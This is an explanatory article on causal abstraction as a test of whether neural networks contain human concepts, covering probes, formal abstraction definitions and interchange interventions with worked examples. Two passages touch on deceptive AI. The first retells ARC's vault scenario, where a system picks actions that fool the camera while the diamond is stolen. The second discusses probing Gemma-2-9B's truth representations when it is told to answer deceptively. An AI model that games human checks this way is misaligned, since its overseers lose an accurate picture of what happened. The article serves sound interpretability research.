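# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a neural network contains a human concept

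## What would show that a network has one of our concepts?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one of the same system. Roughly, it holds when manipulating the detailed model has the effects that the simple model predicts. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained neural networks, took the idea from the formal study of causality and use it to test whether a network has a human concept. They treat the network as the detailed model and an algorithm written by a person as the simple one. The algorithm's inner variables stand for concepts, such as "these two shapes are the same". When the relation holds, something inside the network plays the same causal role as the concept does in the algorithm.

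People want such a test because a network may not use the same concepts they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" qualify, and so would a unit that no human language has a word for, provided the network computes with it consistently. To find out what a network represents as true, we therefore need a rule for identifying which of its internal variables, if any, corresponds to the concept we are asking about.

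*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case where it matters a great deal whether we can find a human concept in a network. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It relies on a trained predictor, which takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing a diamond, because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake on the pedestal. A predictor that gets this footage right must have registered the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the footage doesn't show it. The owners want to use the predictor's internal computation to tell whether the diamond is in the room, so they need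 to know which part of it to examine.

In the simplest case, a short function can translate the predictor's variables into the human concept. A person might think of the diamond's location as one variable with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The function searches the points for the diamond and reports which region it is in. This is easy only because someone has stipulated what the predictor's variables mean. Nobody has done that for a trained network, and its variables may differ from ours more than they do in this example. A predictor might work with atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast events from large social patterns without any variable for an individual person. Christiano and colleagues worry most about internal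 structure that a person would not recognise as an abstraction of any kind. They call the task of finding the correspondence "ontology identification", and ARC described the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty of its report.

Showing that a network has one of our concepts is a separate problem from getting it to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that no training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents is certain to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent already agree on the variables. Without that assumption, the developers would also have to find how their variables correspond to the agent's.

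### Causal models and hidden states

A causal model is a set of variables with one function for each, giving its value from the values of its parent variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small example taken from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect: both pairs match, or both pairs differ. One algorithm for this has four inputs $A_1, \dots, A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

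$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $B_1$ stands for the concept "the first pair match", $B_2$ for the same concept applied to the second pair, and $C$ is the answer.

An intervention fixes a variable's value, overriding the function that would normally set it, and the rest of the model runs as usual. With inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second does not, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and the answer is 0. Fixing $B_2$ at 1 changes the answer to 1, even though the inputs are the same. Interventions separate causes from mere correlates. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses an account from the philosophy of science in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays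 fixed.

A neural network is a causal model already. Its variables are the activations of its units, and its functions are the weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps that produce them. The units come in layers, each computed from the one before, and the list of activations at one layer is a hidden state. In a language model there is one hidden state per layer for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Geiger and colleagues wrote out by hand a tiny network for the matching task, with four inputs $x_1, \dots, x_4$ and two layers of four units. Its first layer computes

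$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1) the hidden state is (1, 0, 0, 0).

We can't tell from any single unit here whether the first pair match. For example, $h_1$ is 0 when they match, but also when the inputs are 0 and 1 in that order. We can tell from the sum $h_1 + h_2$, which is 0 when the pair match and 1 when they differ. A fixed weighting of the units like this one is a direction in activation space, here (1, 1, 0, 0), and the weighted sum measures how far the hidden state extends along it. Much interpretability research looks for concepts along directions. One reason is that transformers, the standard design for language models, pass information from layer to layer through a main channel in which no operation singles out individual units. The linear representation hypothesis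 is the general claim that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their hidden states. Barez and colleagues find good support for it in some cases but also a substantial list of counterexamples, and treat it as a useful approximation.

### Reading a concept off a hidden state

The obvious way to look for a concept is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it. Researchers record the network's hidden state on many inputs that people have labelled for the concept, then train the probe, often a logistic regression, to predict each label from the hidden state. If the probe does well on new inputs, the hidden state carries information about the concept. Researchers have used probing to look for parts of speech, verb tense, grammatical gender and, more recently, truthfulness.

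A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information. In the tiny network, $h_1$ is positive exactly when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$, so a probe of the first hidden state for "the first object is the larger" would score 100%. But every unit in the second layer gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ the same weight, so only their sum affects what follows. Swapping the two values changes nothing downstream, on any input. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

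Trained networks behave this way too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network whose training sentences had varied in tense. Guessing gives 50%. The networks had started from ready-made word vectors, and in versions that started from random ones, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The probes had therefore mostly been detecting information already in the word vectors, so their high accuracy does not show that the network used tense in its task.

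*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probes can succeed on hidden states that don't affect a network's answer and do poorly on ones that do. Huang and Chang trained a vision network to count black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches and keeps a hidden state for each, along with one for a summary token from which it produces its answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's hidden state with the one from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but moving the hidden state of one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment used one network, an artificial task and 20 pairs of images, so it gives little idea how common the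 mismatch is.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model gave the wrong answer while a probe recovered the right one from its final layer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a published truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the hidden state into thousands of learned directions, called features, and ranked these by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%,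 and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference between the first two groups was smaller over five resamplings, which averaged 10.5% for features high on both lists and 5.9% for those only the probe favoured. The features that only the probe favoured therefore did affect the model's answers, but their weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much.

Grammatical category is closely correlated with word identity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe that seems to detect nouns may instead be identifying the word and getting the category from that. More labelled examples do not help if the two go together in all of them.

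Probes are still useful. They take little compute, and Barez and colleagues recommend them for auditing and for narrowing down where to look. Some variants go further. Amnesic probing, for example, deletes the information that a probe has found and checks whether the network's behaviour changes, though the main evidence then comes from the intervention rather than the probe.

### The same causes and the same effects

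The ripples in the pond had the right cause but no relevant effects, which suggests that a test should require both the right causes and the right effects. The structural proposal does this by comparing the network with a high-level model, a simple causal model written by a person, whose inner variables stand for concepts. A variable inside the network corresponds to a concept if it has the same causes and effects as the concept has in the high-level model. For example, $B_2$ in the psychologists' version of the task might stand for "these two faces have the same expression". A variable in the network corresponds to $B_2$ if it depends on the third and fourth inputs in the same way, and if overriding it changes the network's answer as overriding $B_2$ changes $C$.

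Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old idea in the philosophy of mind, that an internal state gets its content from its role in the larger system. They adopt three conditions for saying that a state represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition, but an intervention can test the other two. When we show the circuit two smiling faces and force $B_2$ to 0, it answers as if the expressions differed, as we would expect if $B_2$ meant "same expression" and was wrong.

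Showing that an internal state affects the network's answer is also not enough, because the state must have the right causes too. In Huang and Chang's network, inserting a rectangle's hidden state from the middle layers of a three-object image into a one-object image could raise the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The state influenced the answer but did not reliably encode the count.

To apply the proposal, someone first has to write a high-level model, so the method tests guesses about how a network works but does not supply them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, makes the same criticism of probes, which can test only for properties that a researcher has already thought of. Neither method can find a concept that people have no word for.

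The test also needs a set of interventions on which the two models must agree, and the breadth of that set matters. In the tiny network, no input makes $h_3$ and $h_4$ both positive, so a researcher has to decide whether the models must still agree when both are set to 7.

The test also needs a map that specifies which part of the hidden state corresponds to each high-level variable and how to translate the values. For the tiny network, the map matches $h_3$ and $h_4$ together with $B_2$, and sets $B_2$ to 1 when they are equal. Trained networks are harder to map. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same matching task, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, and a match appeared only after researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. The proposal does not specify which transformations a map may use. A rotation seems modest, but the more freedom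 a researcher takes in constructing the map, the less a match reveals about the network and the more it may be due to the map.

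## When does one causal model count as an abstraction of another?

Scientists faced this question long before neural networks. A litre of gas holds about $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer can predict how heating will change its pressure using a model with a handful of variables. The small model is acceptable because it correctly predicts the effects of interventions such as heating the gas. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) turned this idea into a definition. Later papers have tightened it in stages, each ruling out some bad matches that earlier versions allowed.

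A small election can illustrate all the stages. Three people vote on a proposal, and its supporters may run an advertisement beforehand. In the low-level model, $A$ is 1 if the advertisement runs, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ are the votes (1 for yes), and $W$ is 1 if the proposal passes, which takes at least two yes votes. Each voter has a disposition: to vote yes always, never, or only if the advertisement runs. The high-level model has no individual voters. It has a variable $G$ for the number of yes votes, and in place of the three dispositions it has two numbers, $p$ for how many people always vote yes and $s$ for how many the advertisement would persuade:

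$$G = p + sA, \qquad W = [G \ge 2].$$

The dispositions and the supporters' decision about the advertisement come from outside the model. A full set of these outside values is called a context.

### Intervene then translate, or translate then intervene

Two maps connect the models. The abstraction map $\tau$ translates each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level one. Here it adds up the votes and leaves the rest alone:

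$$\tau(A, X_1, X_2, X_3, W) = (A,\; X_1 + X_2 + X_3,\; W).$$

The intervention map $\omega$ translates interventions. For example, it pairs fixing the votes at (1, 1, 0) with fixing $G$ at 2. The high-level model $H$ is an exact transformation of the low-level model $L$ if, for every low-level intervention $i$ on an agreed list,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $L_i$ is the low-level model with the intervention in place and Run gives the state that results. In words, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Suppose voter 1 always votes yes, voter 2 is persuadable, voter 3 never votes yes, and we make the advertisement run. The low-level model gives the votes (1, 1, 0) and the proposal passes, which translates to $G = 2$, $W = 1$. The high-level model has $p = 1$ and $s = 1$, so fixing $A$ at 1 gives $G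 = 2$ and $W = 1$ directly. Rubenstein and colleagues work with uncertain contexts, so in their version each side of the equation is a probability distribution over high-level states.

Rubenstein and colleagues also put two conditions on $\omega$. It must map at least one low-level intervention to each intervention on the high-level list, so that each one corresponds to something a person could do to the real system. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention consists of another plus some further fixing, their high-level counterparts must stand in the same relation. They give an example of what goes wrong without the order condition. Suppose $X_1$ normally equals 1, $X_2$ varies at random, and the high-level variable $Y$ is their sum. Fixing $X_2$ at 0 makes the sum 1, so we could pair it with fixing $Y$ at 1. Fixing both variables at 0 would be paired with fixing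 $Y$ at 0. The equation holds in both cases. But someone who has fixed $X_2$ can go on to fix $X_1$ at 0 as well, which in the high-level model would mean fixing $Y$ at 0 while it is already fixed at 1.

Not every grouping of variables gives an abstraction. Suppose that voter 1 chairs the meeting and has a double vote, and that the proposal now needs three of the four votes. The proposal passes with votes (1, 1, 0) and fails with votes (0, 1, 1), but two people vote yes in both cases. Fixing the votes either way therefore translates to fixing $G$ at 2, and no rule for computing $W$ from $G$ can give both outcomes. We have to change the grouping, either by counting the chair's vote twice in $G$ or by giving the chair a separate variable.

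Medical researchers once made the same mistake. They treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher totals increased heart disease, and others found that they reduced it. The total combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, so the result depended on which kind the diet changed.

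Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a condition under which averaging is safe. Take $n$ causes and $m$ effects, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. If every cause has the same total weight $a$, summed over all the effects, then the averages obey

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{an}{m} \times \text{average cause} + \text{noise},$$

and the model with just the two averages is an exact transformation of the full one. (The original paper prints the coefficient as $a/m$. Beckers and Halpern, whose work comes next, print it correctly.) Equal weights mean that it doesn't matter how a given total is spread over the causes, which is exactly what fails for cholesterol and for the chair's double vote. The theorem covers only interventions that set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. With a longer list of interventions the transformation would no longer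 be exact.

### Bad matches that satisfy the equation

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is much too permissive, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences. In the earlier example, the chair has a double vote, but in the faulty high-level model, two yes votes are always enough. If interventions are allowed only on the advertisement and the three voters always share the same disposition, the count is always 0 or 3, so the double vote never matters. The faulty model is then an exact transformation of the election, even though it gets the voting rules wrong.

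Their own, more extreme example uses any two deterministic models, however unrelated. Each model is certain to be in one particular context, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. If $\tau$ sends every state of either model to the single state that the other is in, then each model is an exact transformation of the other.

Their first repair is the uniform transformation, which requires the equation to hold under every probability distribution over low-level contexts, with a suitable high-level distribution for each. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities. There must be a map from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that the equation holds in each context separately. In the original election, this map replaces the three dispositions with $p$ and $s$. The faulty model of the chair's election fails this condition, because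 in a context where the chair never votes yes and the others always do, two people vote yes and the proposal is rejected.

The pair of unrelated models still passes this test under the definition as printed, because its $\tau$ maps every state to the same state, so the equation holds for every distribution. Beckers and Halpern write that the pair fails this test too, but it is a later requirement on $\tau$ that excludes it.

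They give two further examples that pass the uniform test but shouldn't. In the first, both models have two binary variables. In one model $X_2$ copies $X_1$, and in the other the variables are unrelated. The only allowed interventions are fixing $X_1$ in the copying model and fixing both variables at the same value in the other. Let $\tau$ leave every state as it is, and let $\omega$ pair "fix $X_1$ at 1" with "fix both at 1". Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them. The problem is that $\omega$ pairs an intervention on one variable with an intervention on two, even though $\tau$ treats the variables as the same in both models.

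In the other example, the high-level model contains more than the low-level one because it is a copy with an added switch. Its variables behave as in the original when the switch is on and arbitrarily when it is off. If $\tau$ maps every low-level state to a high-level state with the switch on, the test never covers the arbitrary behavior.

### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

The next definition, $\tau$-abstraction, computes $\omega$ from $\tau$ instead of leaving it to be chosen. A low-level intervention fixes the values of some variables, and $\tau$ translates every complete low-level state that agrees with those values into a high-level state. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values and all the others are free, then fixing those variables at those values is the high-level counterpart. Otherwise, the intervention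 has no counterpart and is excluded from the comparison.

In the election, fixing the votes at (1, 1, 0) leaves $A$ and $W$ free, and every state on the list translates to one with $G = 2$, so the high-level counterpart is fixing $G$ at 2. Fixing only $X_1$ at 1 allows $G$ to be 1, 2 or 3, but not 0. This neither fixes $G$ at one value nor allows all its values, so fixing a single person's vote has no high-level counterpart. The lists include states that the model's own functions would never produce, such as three yes votes and a failed proposal, because intervening on $W$ could produce them.

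For a $\tau$-abstraction, $\tau$ must also map at least one low-level state to each high-level state, and the map between contexts must do the same for contexts. The model with the switch fails this requirement because no low-level state maps to "off", and the unrelated models fail it because their $\tau$ maps every low-level state to the same high-level state. The two models that disagree about copying are ruled out because their $\tau$ leaves states unchanged, so fixing $X_1$ in one model can only correspond to fixing $X_1$ in the other.

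Strong $\tau$-abstraction also removes the researcher's choice of which interventions go on the list. The list must contain every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and those counterparts must include every possible high-level intervention. The election example meets both requirements because we can fix $A$, $G$ and $W$ separately or in any combination, and the three ways of making $G$ equal to 2 all have the same consequences.

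Beckers and Halpern describe a physical model that is a $\tau$-abstraction but not a strong one. The low-level variables are an object's mass $m$, speed $v$ and height $h$, and the high-level ones are its kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and its potential energy $9.81mh$. If we fix only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable speed and height, so by the rule above, fixing the mass counts as doing nothing. But if we double the mass of a moving object above the ground, both its energies double. The models agree if we allow only interventions that set all three quantities together, and such a restricted abstraction may be enough for some purposes.

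Coverage can fail as well. For example, a model of a 100 by 100 pixel grid might have one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too, so fixing the upper count at 5,000 restricts the left count. Beckers and Halpern count this as a $\tau$-abstraction but not a strong one.

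### Separate groups of variables

Constructive abstraction is the strictest of their definitions. It is a strong abstraction in which $\tau$ splits into separate functions, one for each high-level variable, and each function takes as input its own non-overlapping group of low-level variables. In the election, the groups are $\{A\}$, $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ and $\{W\}$. The first function copies $A$, the second adds $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the third copies $W$. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful definition in practice. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) shows that it is equivalent to $\alpha$-abstraction, a definition that other researchers developed separately and that starts from an explicit assignment of low-level variables to high-level ones.

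The definition permits one extra group of low-level variables, which $\tau$ ignores, but fixing any of them must not change anything the high-level model describes. This is because fixing an ignored variable leaves every high-level state possible, so the intervention counts as doing nothing. Suppose we leave the advertisement out of the high-level model of the election. Fixing $A$ then counts as doing nothing, yet it can change the votes, so the abstraction fails. Taken literally, this condition is severe for a neural network, where most activations may belong to no variable in the algorithm and still affect the output.

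Requiring separate groups may not exclude anything that strong abstraction allows. Beckers and Halpern conjecture, without proof, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given a few minor technical conditions. One of their examples, retold here as a story, suggests why they might expect this. Two panels each approve a plan if any member votes yes. Each panel has one member of its own, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they share a third, $X_3$. The high-level variables are the two decisions, $X_1 \lor X_3$ and $X_2 \lor X_3$, where $\lor$ means "or".

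The groups overlap, yet every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. To make the first panel approve without constraining the second, we fix $X_1$ at 1. To make it refuse, we fix $X_1$ and $X_3$ at 0, and the second panel's decision still depends on $X_2$. But the overlap breaks the match between the models when we fix only the shared member's vote, $X_3$, at 0. All four combinations of decisions remain possible, so this counts as doing nothing in the high-level model. Yet if that member would have voted yes and the others no, it changes both panels' decisions from approval to refusal. If something similar happens with every overlap, the conjecture is true.

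*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) rebuilds the theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose, and offers counterexamples. In the simplest, two real-valued variables together affect a third. The pair of values is a point in a plane, and the two concepts are perpendicular directions in that plane, tilted relative to the original axes. Each concept depends on both variables, so the groups of variables overlap. In a second example, three concepts share the same plane, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

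These examples do not refute the conjecture as Beckers and Halpern stated it. In their framework, an intervention fixes one or more of the original variables. Fixing one variable confines the point to a line parallel to an axis, and both tilted concepts vary along that line. Fixing both variables fixes both concepts. Because no intervention fixes one concept and leaves the other free, some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart, and the abstraction is not strong. The example with three concepts fails before interventions matter, because two coordinates cannot produce every combination of three linear readings. Englberger and Dhami need a wider class of interventions that includes moving the point along a tilted direction.

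### Interventions on new variables

Interpretability research needs this wider class too, because networks often seem to encode concepts in directions that span several units. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to allow it, leaving out probabilities because a trained network is deterministic. A "hard" intervention fixes a variable's value, as in the examples so far. A "soft" intervention replaces the function that determines the variable's value with another, which need not be constant. The most general operation, an "interventional", produces a new function from the existing one.

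For example, suppose a variable's values are whole numbers and we want to fix its tens digit at 4, so that 273 becomes 243 and 918 becomes 948. A replacement function chosen without regard to the old one, such as a constant, will not do this in every model. The interventional runs the old function and then sets the tens digit of the result to 4. This works just like a hard intervention on a tens-digit variable, even though the original model has no such variable.

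Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations an intervention algebra if it has two properties. When two operations have different targets, their order makes no difference. When they have the same target, the later one completely overrides the earlier one. We can treat the members of an intervention algebra as hard interventions on a new set of variables. Interventionals that fix digits have both properties, but one that swaps 0 and 1 in a variable's output lacks the second, because applying it twice restores the original function.

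Translation into new variables is then a formal operation of its own. Let $\tau$ be any invertible map from states of a model to states described in new variables, and let $F$ stand for all the model's functions applied at once. The translated model has the functions

$$F^*(v^*) = \tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big).$$

To compute the new variables, we translate back to the old ones, apply the old functions and translate forward again. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 when two binary inputs are both 1. Its two middle variables hold the inputs, but in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees:

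$$Y_1 = 0.940\,x_1 + 0.342\,x_2, \qquad Y_2 = -0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2.$$

With inputs (1, 0), the middle variables are (0.940, −0.342). To find out what the model would do if its internal copy of the second input were 1 and its copy of the first stayed the same, we have to change both middle variables, to (1.282, 0.598). After we rotate the coordinates back, the middle variables are $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output is 1 when their sum is 2, and the same change is an ordinary intervention on one variable.

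Geiger and colleagues prove that a translation of this kind always gives an exact transformation, in which each hard intervention on the new variables corresponds to an interventional on the old ones. The theorem holds for every invertible $\tau$, however complicated, and the two models carry the same information. A test can fail only later, when the researcher groups the new variables and compares the result with an algorithm. In practice, researchers usually learn the new variables from data.

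The grouping step drops some variables, merges the variables in each group into one, and merges values. The election has no variables to drop. Merging the three votes gives one variable with eight possible values, and merging the values with equal totals leaves four. Merging values determines how fine-grained a concept is. Geiger and colleagues cite a well-known philosophical example in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson would be misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so the value "red" describes the cause better than "crimson".

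Geiger and colleagues also let $\tau$ be undefined for some states, whereas Beckers and Halpern require it to cover all of them. In the tiny network for the matching task, this helps with the setting where $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 7. A map based only on whether the two values are equal would classify this state as a match, but the next layer responds to their sum, which is 14 here and 0 for a real match. A researcher can leave $\tau$ undefined for such states, and the equation then doesn't apply to them. This makes the abstraction easier to satisfy but weakens the claim about the network. The equation must still hold exactly for the remaining states, although Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version.

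### Starting from the high-level model

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, also use category theory, and they precisely define the two-step procedure of translating into new variables and then grouping them. Earlier work had used such "distributed" abstractions without defining the resulting relation between the models. Rubenstein and colleagues had already proved that exact transformations compose, which helps here because it means an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original model. Lorenz and Tull prove that if the grouping step is constructive, the whole procedure gives a strong abstraction, under a definition of "strong" that allows interventions on the new variables. Under that definition, a strong abstraction need not be constructive in terms of the original variables, as the tilted directions were meant to illustrate.

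The definitions so far start from low-level interventions and look for high-level counterparts. Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is more naturally a map in the other direction. For each set of high-level variables, we take the corresponding groups of low-level variables and require the two models to agree whenever we set every variable in those groups. The comparison leaves out interventions on variables that the high-level model ignores. The election model without the advertisement therefore qualifies as an abstraction again, and the supporters' decision about the advertisement becomes part of the context that determines the vote count. This version suits neural networks better, but it also counts more models as abstractions.

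Suppose the low-level election has two more variables, $R = A$ and $S = -A$, and that the proposal passes when $X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + R + S$ is at least 2. The extra terms cancel, so the high-level model still predicts the effect of setting the advertisement, the full set of votes or the outcome. It therefore counts as a constructive abstraction in Lorenz and Tull's sense. Yet the low-level model now has a route from the advertisement to the outcome that bypasses the votes, and the high-level model does not. Beckers and Halpern's definition would exclude this case, because fixing $R$ alone can change the outcome.

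Lorenz and Tull introduce a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, that also excludes it. Each high-level function must correspond to a specific piece of the low-level model, and the pieces must fit together as the high-level functions do. For deterministic models such as neural networks, they prove that this adds only a condition on how the low-level variables are connected. Any path from one high-level variable's group of low-level variables to another's must pass through the group of one of the second variable's high-level parents. Englberger and Dhami's definition of abstraction gives the same relation after a correction that Lorenz and Tull consider necessary. The condition looks hard to meet in a transformer, whose residual stream carries information past every layer, unless the groups include most of the hidden state. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether the constructive abstractions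 that matter in practice satisfy it.

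## How does an interchange intervention test a network?

All these definitions compare two models under matching interventions, so applying them to a network requires an intervention on the network that matches the one on the algorithm. Intervening on the algorithm is easy. If it has a variable for a running total, we can set that variable to 9. Intervening on the network is harder, because nobody knows in advance which activations represent 9. In an interchange intervention, we run the network on another input whose running total is 9, copy the resulting activations, and paste them into the run we want to change.

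Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A person might add the first two digits and then the third. As a causal model, this algorithm has two inner variables, $T = x + y$ and $W = z$, and outputs $T + W$. The researcher guesses that a particular group of activations in the network, $L$, plays the role of $T$. The test uses a base input, say (1, 2, 3), which the network is processing, and a source input, say (4, 5, 6), which supplies the value to be swapped into $L$.

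1. Run the network on the source input and record the activations in $L$.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activations when the computation reaches it. Everything after $L$ runs as usual.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. $T$ takes its value for the source input, which is 9, and $W$ keeps its value for the base input, which is 3, so the algorithm outputs 12.
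4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

If the network still outputs 6, the normal answer for the base input, then $L$ does not hold the total in a form that the network uses. If it outputs 15, the normal answer for the source input, then swapping $L$ transferred $z$ as well as the total.

There are 1,000 possible inputs here and so a million pairs of base and source. The share of pairs on which the two models agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

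$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{T \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output for base input $b$ when $L$ has the activations it would have for source input $s$, and $H_{T \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. In the theory paper that extended abstraction to new variables, Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of measures. To define such a measure, a researcher chooses how to score the similarity of two outcomes, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the scores. IIA scores each pair of outcomes as 1 or 0 and averages the scores.

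When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing in either model, so IIA on those pairs is how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. IIA depends only on final outputs. If the algorithm has an inner variable that never affects its answer, we could assign that variable to any part of an accurate network that has no effect on the network's output and score 100%. The test is therefore informative only about variables that affect the algorithm's answer.

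### A network small enough to test completely

The tiny network for the matching task, which Geiger and colleagues wrote out by hand, has only 16 possible inputs if each object is 0 or 1. Its first layer computes the differences $h_1, \dots, h_4$ given earlier. The rest of the network depends only on two sums of these, $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. Each sum is 0 when its pair match and 1 when they differ. The second layer and the output are

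$$k_1 = \max(0, p - q), \quad k_2 = \max(0, q - p), \quad k_3 = p, \quad k_4 = q,$$

$$y = \max(0,\; k_1 + k_2 - 0.99\,k_3 - 0.99\,k_4).$$

We read $y = 0$ as the answer 1 (the two pairs stand in the same relation) and a positive $y$ as the answer 0. If exactly one pair matches, $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$ and the answer is 0. If both match, $y$ is 0. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, which the maximum turns into 0. The minus signs are needed because with weights of +0.99, two differing pairs would give $y = 1.98$ and the wrong answer.

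(With binary inputs, the network could do without $k_3$ and $k_4$ altogether. They matter when objects can have other values. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 0) both differ, but by different amounts, so $k_1 + k_2$ is positive even though the answer should be 1.)

The circuit's variable $B_1$ stands for "the first pair match", and the map assigns it to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together. In this example, the base input is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The base gives the hidden state (0, 0, 1, 0), so $y = 0.01$ and the answer is 0. The source gives the hidden state (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the source's values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ into the base run changes the hidden state to (1, 0, 1, 0). Now $p$ and $q$ are both 1, $y$ is 0, and the answer changes to 1.

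The circuit's answer also changes from 0 to 1. The base input has $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. The source input has $B_1 = 0$, and putting that value into the base run makes $B_1$ and $B_2$ equal. The network normally outputs 0 on both inputs, so the swap cannot have copied the answer 1 from the source run.

All 256 pairs of base and source pass. After the swap, $p$ comes from the source and $q$ from the base, and the network answers 1 exactly when the two are equal, as the circuit does. For the same reason, the swaps for $B_2$ all pass, and so do those that take $B_1$ from one source and $B_2$ from another. Geiger and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network for the same task, with three possible shapes for each object. That gives 81 possible inputs, 6,561 swaps for each inner variable and 531,441 swaps that draw on two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed on all the swaps.

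### A wrong assignment

Suppose a researcher assigns $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone and leaves $h_2$ out. This is a natural mistake, since $h_1$ is clearly involved in comparing the first pair. The network now passes on 176 of the 256 pairs, an IIA of 68.75%. Whether a swap passes depends only on the first pair of objects in each input:

| First pair in the base | Source's first pair equal | Source's first pair (1, 0) | Source's first pair (0, 1) |
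|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 64 pass | 32 pass | 32 fail |
| (1, 0) | 32 pass | 16 pass | 16 fail |
| (0, 1) | 32 fail | 16 pass | 16 pass |

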